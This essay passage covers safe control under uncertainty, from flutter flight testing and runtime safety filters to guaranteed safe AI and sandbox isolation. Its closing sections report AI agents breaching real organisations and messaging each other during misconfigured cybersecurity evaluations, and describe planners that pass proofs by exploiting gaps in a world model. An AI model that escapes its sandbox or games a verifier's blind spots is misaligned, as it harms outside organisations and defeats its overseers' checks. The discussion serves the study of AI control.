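Hühnerbein and colleagues set up two searches over such explanations. An optimistic search finds the smallest uncertainty that could account for the data, and a pessimistic one finds a bound large enough to cover every explanation consistent with the data. If δ may be up to 20 per cent in either direction, the cart's readings fit a disturbance bound of only 0.017 m/s², but they also fit a disturbance of 0.65 m/s², which would mean a 5 kg cart and a strong tailwind. If δ has no limit, the pessimistic search finds no bound, because for any headwind, a light enough cart would produce the same readings.

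They prove that more data can raise the optimistic figure but never lower it. A controller that uses this figure relies on the smallest bound consistent with the data so far, and its designer should expect to raise the bound later. The pessimistic figure is safer, but it too describes only the disturbances during the recording and puts no limit on later ones.

### Widening the envelope

Flight testing shows how engineers use these comparisons when a mistake could kill the pilot. An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds and heights at which its engineers have cleared it to fly. One danger outside the envelope is flutter, a vibration of the wing that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy the aircraft. It starts above a speed that nobody knows exactly beforehand. The crew therefore starts at a moderate speed, makes the wing vibrate, measures the response and decides whether to go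 a little faster.

The traditional measure is damping, or how quickly the vibration dies away. Damping falls to zero at the flutter speed, so a downward trend is a warning, but the trend can be hard to extrapolate. *Flutterometer* (Lind and Brenner, 2000) proposes using a model as well. At each test point, the method enlarges the model's error bounds until the flight data no longer invalidate it. It then calculates the lowest speed at which any system within those bounds would flutter.

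*Flight Testing with the Flutterometer* (Lind, 2003) describes a trial in which NASA mounted a small wing, 18 inches in span, under an F-15 and flew it at 21 test points in March and April 2001, increasing the speed until the wing fluttered. Before the flights, Lind discarded an early computer model because tiny changes in mass produced huge changes in its predicted flutter speed, and because it couldn't match the ground vibration tests. He built another model partly from those tests. The sensors picked up much more noise in flight than on the ground, and Lind could only guess why.

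At a test point at Mach 0.60 and 20,000 feet, the data required the model to allow for errors of 4 per cent in stiffness, 2 per cent in the aerodynamic forces, 18 per cent in the excitation, 70 per cent in the sensor measurements and 73 per cent in structural damping. The predictions, in knots of equivalent airspeed (which adjusts for thinner air at height), were:

| | Flutter speed |
|---|---|
| Worst case within the error bounds | 405 knots |
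| Model alone | 445 knots |
| Actual | about 460 knots |

The aircraft was flying at only about 270 knots at that point, so the worst-case prediction gave plenty of warning. The damping of the critical vibration showed no sign of worsening until at least 375 knots. Flutter began while the aircraft was accelerating from the last test point to the next.

The trial is weaker evidence for the method than the table suggests. The model alone already underestimated the flutter speed, so the worst-case speed was bound to be below the true one, as Lind acknowledges. A model that overestimated it would have been a harder test. The result also depended on how Lind attributed the mismatch. He notes that the flutter speed depends mostly on stiffness and aerodynamic forces, where the error bounds were small. If he had attributed more of the mismatch to stiffness and less to the sensors, the worst-case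 speed would have been lower.

Every step to a higher speed relies on the inductive assumption that the model's errors at the next test point, and on the way there, will stay within the bounds that fit the data so far. Lind and Brenner discuss two ways of setting those bounds. A local approach uses only the data from the current test point, so the bounds can be too optimistic if the vibrations there don't reveal an important error. A global approach uses all the data so far, so the bounds never shrink, and an error seen once counts as possible everywhere. But these bounds can't account for an effect that no test point has revealed.

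Their simulated test of an F/A-18 fighter includes a change of this kind. The model assumed full tanks, but the simulated aircraft became lighter as it burned fuel. This lowered the dynamic pressure (the pressure of the oncoming air) at which it would flutter from 2,360 to 2,255 pounds per square foot, while the test was raising the pressure towards that limit. The method raised its allowance for damping error from 15 to 21 per cent over the test, and its predictions stayed on the safe side. Very close to flutter, however, the validation calculation had numerical problems and no longer raised the allowance.

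The inductive assumption is weakest where the physics changes, as it does near the speed of sound. Lind and Brenner say that models are typically less accurate there than at lower speeds, and suggest separate error bounds for each regime. NASA (2026) describes the envelope expansion of its X-59, an experimental aircraft designed to fly supersonically without a loud boom, as taking the aircraft faster and higher while validating safety and performance. According to AIN (2026), the first block of test points stops just below the speed of sound, at Mach 0.95 and 43,000 feet, and the pilots were not due to retract the landing gear until the fifth flight.

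Aviation Week's *NASA's X-59 Returns to Flight After False Positive Cockpit Warning* (2026) reports that the X-59's third flight went above 13,000 feet and its fourth reached 20,000 feet. The plan is to clear the aircraft to Mach 1.5 and 60,000 feet. Its later passes over communities need only Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet, so engineers will already have test data for those conditions and won't have to extrapolate. By August the aircraft had made 25 flights, and NASA says that each one provides data to check the models and predictions.

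A mismatch can also come from the instruments. The X-59's second flight ended early because of a cockpit warning, and NASA later found that the indicator's instrumentation was incorrectly installed. Later tests produced other alerts during certain manoeuvres. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA prepares X-59 for first supersonic flight after completing subsonic testing* reports that these alerts did not affect safety and that the team planned to adjust the thresholds before going supersonic. Such adjustments are routine, but this one amounts to raising a bound after data have exceeded it, which is justified only if the engineers know why the readings were harmless.

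### Checks while the controller runs

In the F/A-18 simulation, most calculations took less than a minute and the longest took two and a half minutes. A flight crew can wait that long for an analysis, but a learning controller has to make the comparison itself before its next action.

In 2018 Jaime Fisac and colleagues published a framework designed to keep a system within its constraints while using any learning algorithm. It starts with a rough model of the system and estimated bounds on the disturbances. For each state, it calculates how close the worst disturbances could bring the system to breaking a constraint if the controller responds as well as possible. The safe region consists of the states where some margin would remain. The learning algorithm can take any action inside this region, and a backup controller takes over at the edge. The region can grow as data improve the estimates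 of the disturbances.

The framework also checks whether recent measurements agree with those estimates. If they don't, it stops relying on the calculated edge and switches to the backup controller earlier, while the system has more room. In an experiment, a quadrotor learned a suitable controller by trial and error without crashing, even though the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. It also retreated from a strong disturbance that the experimenters introduced.

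Retreating is sensible, but it relies partly on the model that has just failed. States further from the edge must still be safer, and the backup action must still move the system towards them. Both conditions hold if the wind is somewhat stronger than expected, but not if a motor has started to run backwards.

The 2026 method of Wendl and colleagues compares predicted cost with a budget, which does not test the model behind the prediction. If the model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is small, the predicted cost is too low, and the error becomes apparent only as the real cost accumulates. The safety theorem rules out this case by assuming that, with high probability, the true dynamics lie inside the model's error band in every episode.

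Data can partly test that assumption too. Wendl and colleagues define the set of plausible dynamics as the overlap of the bands from all episodes so far. If the bands from two episodes don't overlap at some state, at least one of those bands must be wrong.

Smith and Doyle suggested running their test continuously to detect faults. The smallest error and disturbance needed to explain recent data should grow gradually as parts wear out and jump if something breaks. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) applies the same idea to systems that switch between several simple modes. It adds that a refuted model indicates abnormal behaviour only if the model was precise to begin with. Otherwise, the model may have been refuted only because it described the healthy system badly.

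### Whether the warning comes in time

Detecting a false assumption is useful only if the controller can still keep the system safe. Suppose the cart is rolling towards the wall at 3 metres per second. Its controller assumes that it can slow down at 2 m/s² and starts braking 2.25 metres away, but the floor is icy and allows only 1 m/s². The controller can detect the error from an accurate sensor's first reading, a tenth of a second later. By then the cart needs 4.2 metres to stop and has less than 2, so it hits the wall at 2.1 metres per second.

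The controller could test the brakes earlier, but gentle braking is not enough, because ice that allows a deceleration of up to 1 m/s² passes every test at 0.5 m/s². The cart has to brake at full force at least 4.5 metres from the wall. Even then, the result applies only to the stretch of floor where it braked.

Smaller faults can go unnoticed for longer and do more harm. Suppose each velocity reading may be wrong by up to 0.05 metres per second, and a fault adds a constant acceleration b that the model doesn't include. The controller can't reliably detect the fault until the fault has changed the velocity by 0.1 metres per second, which takes 0.1/b seconds. By then the cart is 0.005/b metres from where the model predicts.

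| Unexplained acceleration | Time until certain | Distance from prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s² | 0.5 seconds | 2.5 cm |
| 0.02 m/s² | 5 seconds | 25 cm |
| 0.002 m/s² | 50 seconds | 2.5 m |

A position sensor would catch the slow fault much earlier. In general, the safety margin has to include how far a fault can move the system before the controller detects it. The controller also has to monitor the right quantity. In the simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, the output looked settled while the gain drifted towards instability, so an alarm on the output alone would have sounded late.

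A more sensitive alarm sounds sooner but also gives more false warnings, because noise alone crosses a low threshold more often. If the controller retreats at every warning, the machine gets little done, and its operators will be tempted to raise the threshold or switch the alarm off.

### Agents that act on software and people

Assumptions are harder to test for an AI agent that runs commands, sends messages and uses websites than for the cart's controller, which has numbers to compare. Nearly identical actions by the agent can have completely different effects, so no useful Lipschitz constant covers them. For example, one stray space in a delete command can erase everything on the disk instead of a single folder. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between two emails so that it predicts how differently their readers will react. Other people's behaviour has no known bound either,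 and some of them may be trying to mislead the agent.

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check.

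They correspond roughly to a safe controller's uncertainty class, its constraints and the calculation that certifies its actions.

This approach is attractive partly because nobody has to understand how the AI system works inside. A powerful, untrusted program can search for a plan and a proof, and a small trusted program can check the proof. The designers must also write down their assumptions, so that others can criticise them.

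The most serious objection is that the proof applies to the world model, which may differ from the real world. This is also true of robots. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees "can only be derived from the assumptions and structure" of the formal problem. An engineer can test most of those assumptions for a cart on the track. A model of how people, markets and computer networks respond to an AI system would be far larger, and tests could still refute it but not prove it correct. Data would also be scarcest for rare disasters, which the proof is most needed to prevent.

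A capable planner makes errors in the model more dangerous. If the planner searches through millions of plans for one that achieves its goal and passes the check, it may well find one that passes only because the model leaves something out. For example, if the model omits that a log file is public, writing a password to that file looks harmless. Random disturbances would rarely expose such a gap, but a search can find it even if the planner has no intention to deceive.

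The specification is also hard to write. "Keep the cart's position below P" is already mathematical, but turning "don't harm anyone" into mathematics requires many decisions about what counts as harm.

The proof is still valid if the world model is inaccurate, as long as the model allows for every outcome that could really happen. It can also include outcomes that couldn't happen, just as a disturbance bound can safely be too large. But too much caution can make the model useless, since allowing for every possible human reaction may leave no action that can be proved safe. The approach is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks. If an AI system writes a program to sort a list, the rules of the programming language can serve as most of the world model, and a proof that the program sorts correctly is useful. For an agent with an email account, it is hard to see what model would be both cautious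 enough and useful.

Wendl and colleagues show how far a small version can go in 2026. They cite Dalrymple's paper on the need to avoid catastrophic outcomes, and their method has counterparts to all three components: a set of plausible dynamics, a budget for unsafe behaviour and a safety theorem. But the theorem relies on Lipschitz constants and a norm bound, and a version for the open internet would need other assumptions.

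### When isolation fails

Designers who have no model of the outside world can try to cut the agent off from it by running the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to real systems. If the isolation is complete, they don't need to know how the outside world would respond to the agent. Cybersecurity tests depend heavily on this assumption, because the agent's task may be to break into a computer, which is harmless only if the computer is part of the test.

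In July 2026 the assumption turned out to be false at two laboratories. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had found on 20 July that its agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated that incident and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

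When a disturbance bound is slightly too low, the cart may still stop in time because it has some margin left. But a sandbox with one open connection can expose the agent to the whole internet, for which the designers have no model and no margin. The warnings also came late. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source a week after it ended.

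Engineers can test part of the assumption before an agent starts by trying to reach an outside address from within the sandbox. If they reach it, the isolation has failed, but if they don't, they have ruled out only the route they tried. Physically disconnecting the machines rules out every network route, but it limits the agents to tasks that need no outside connection.
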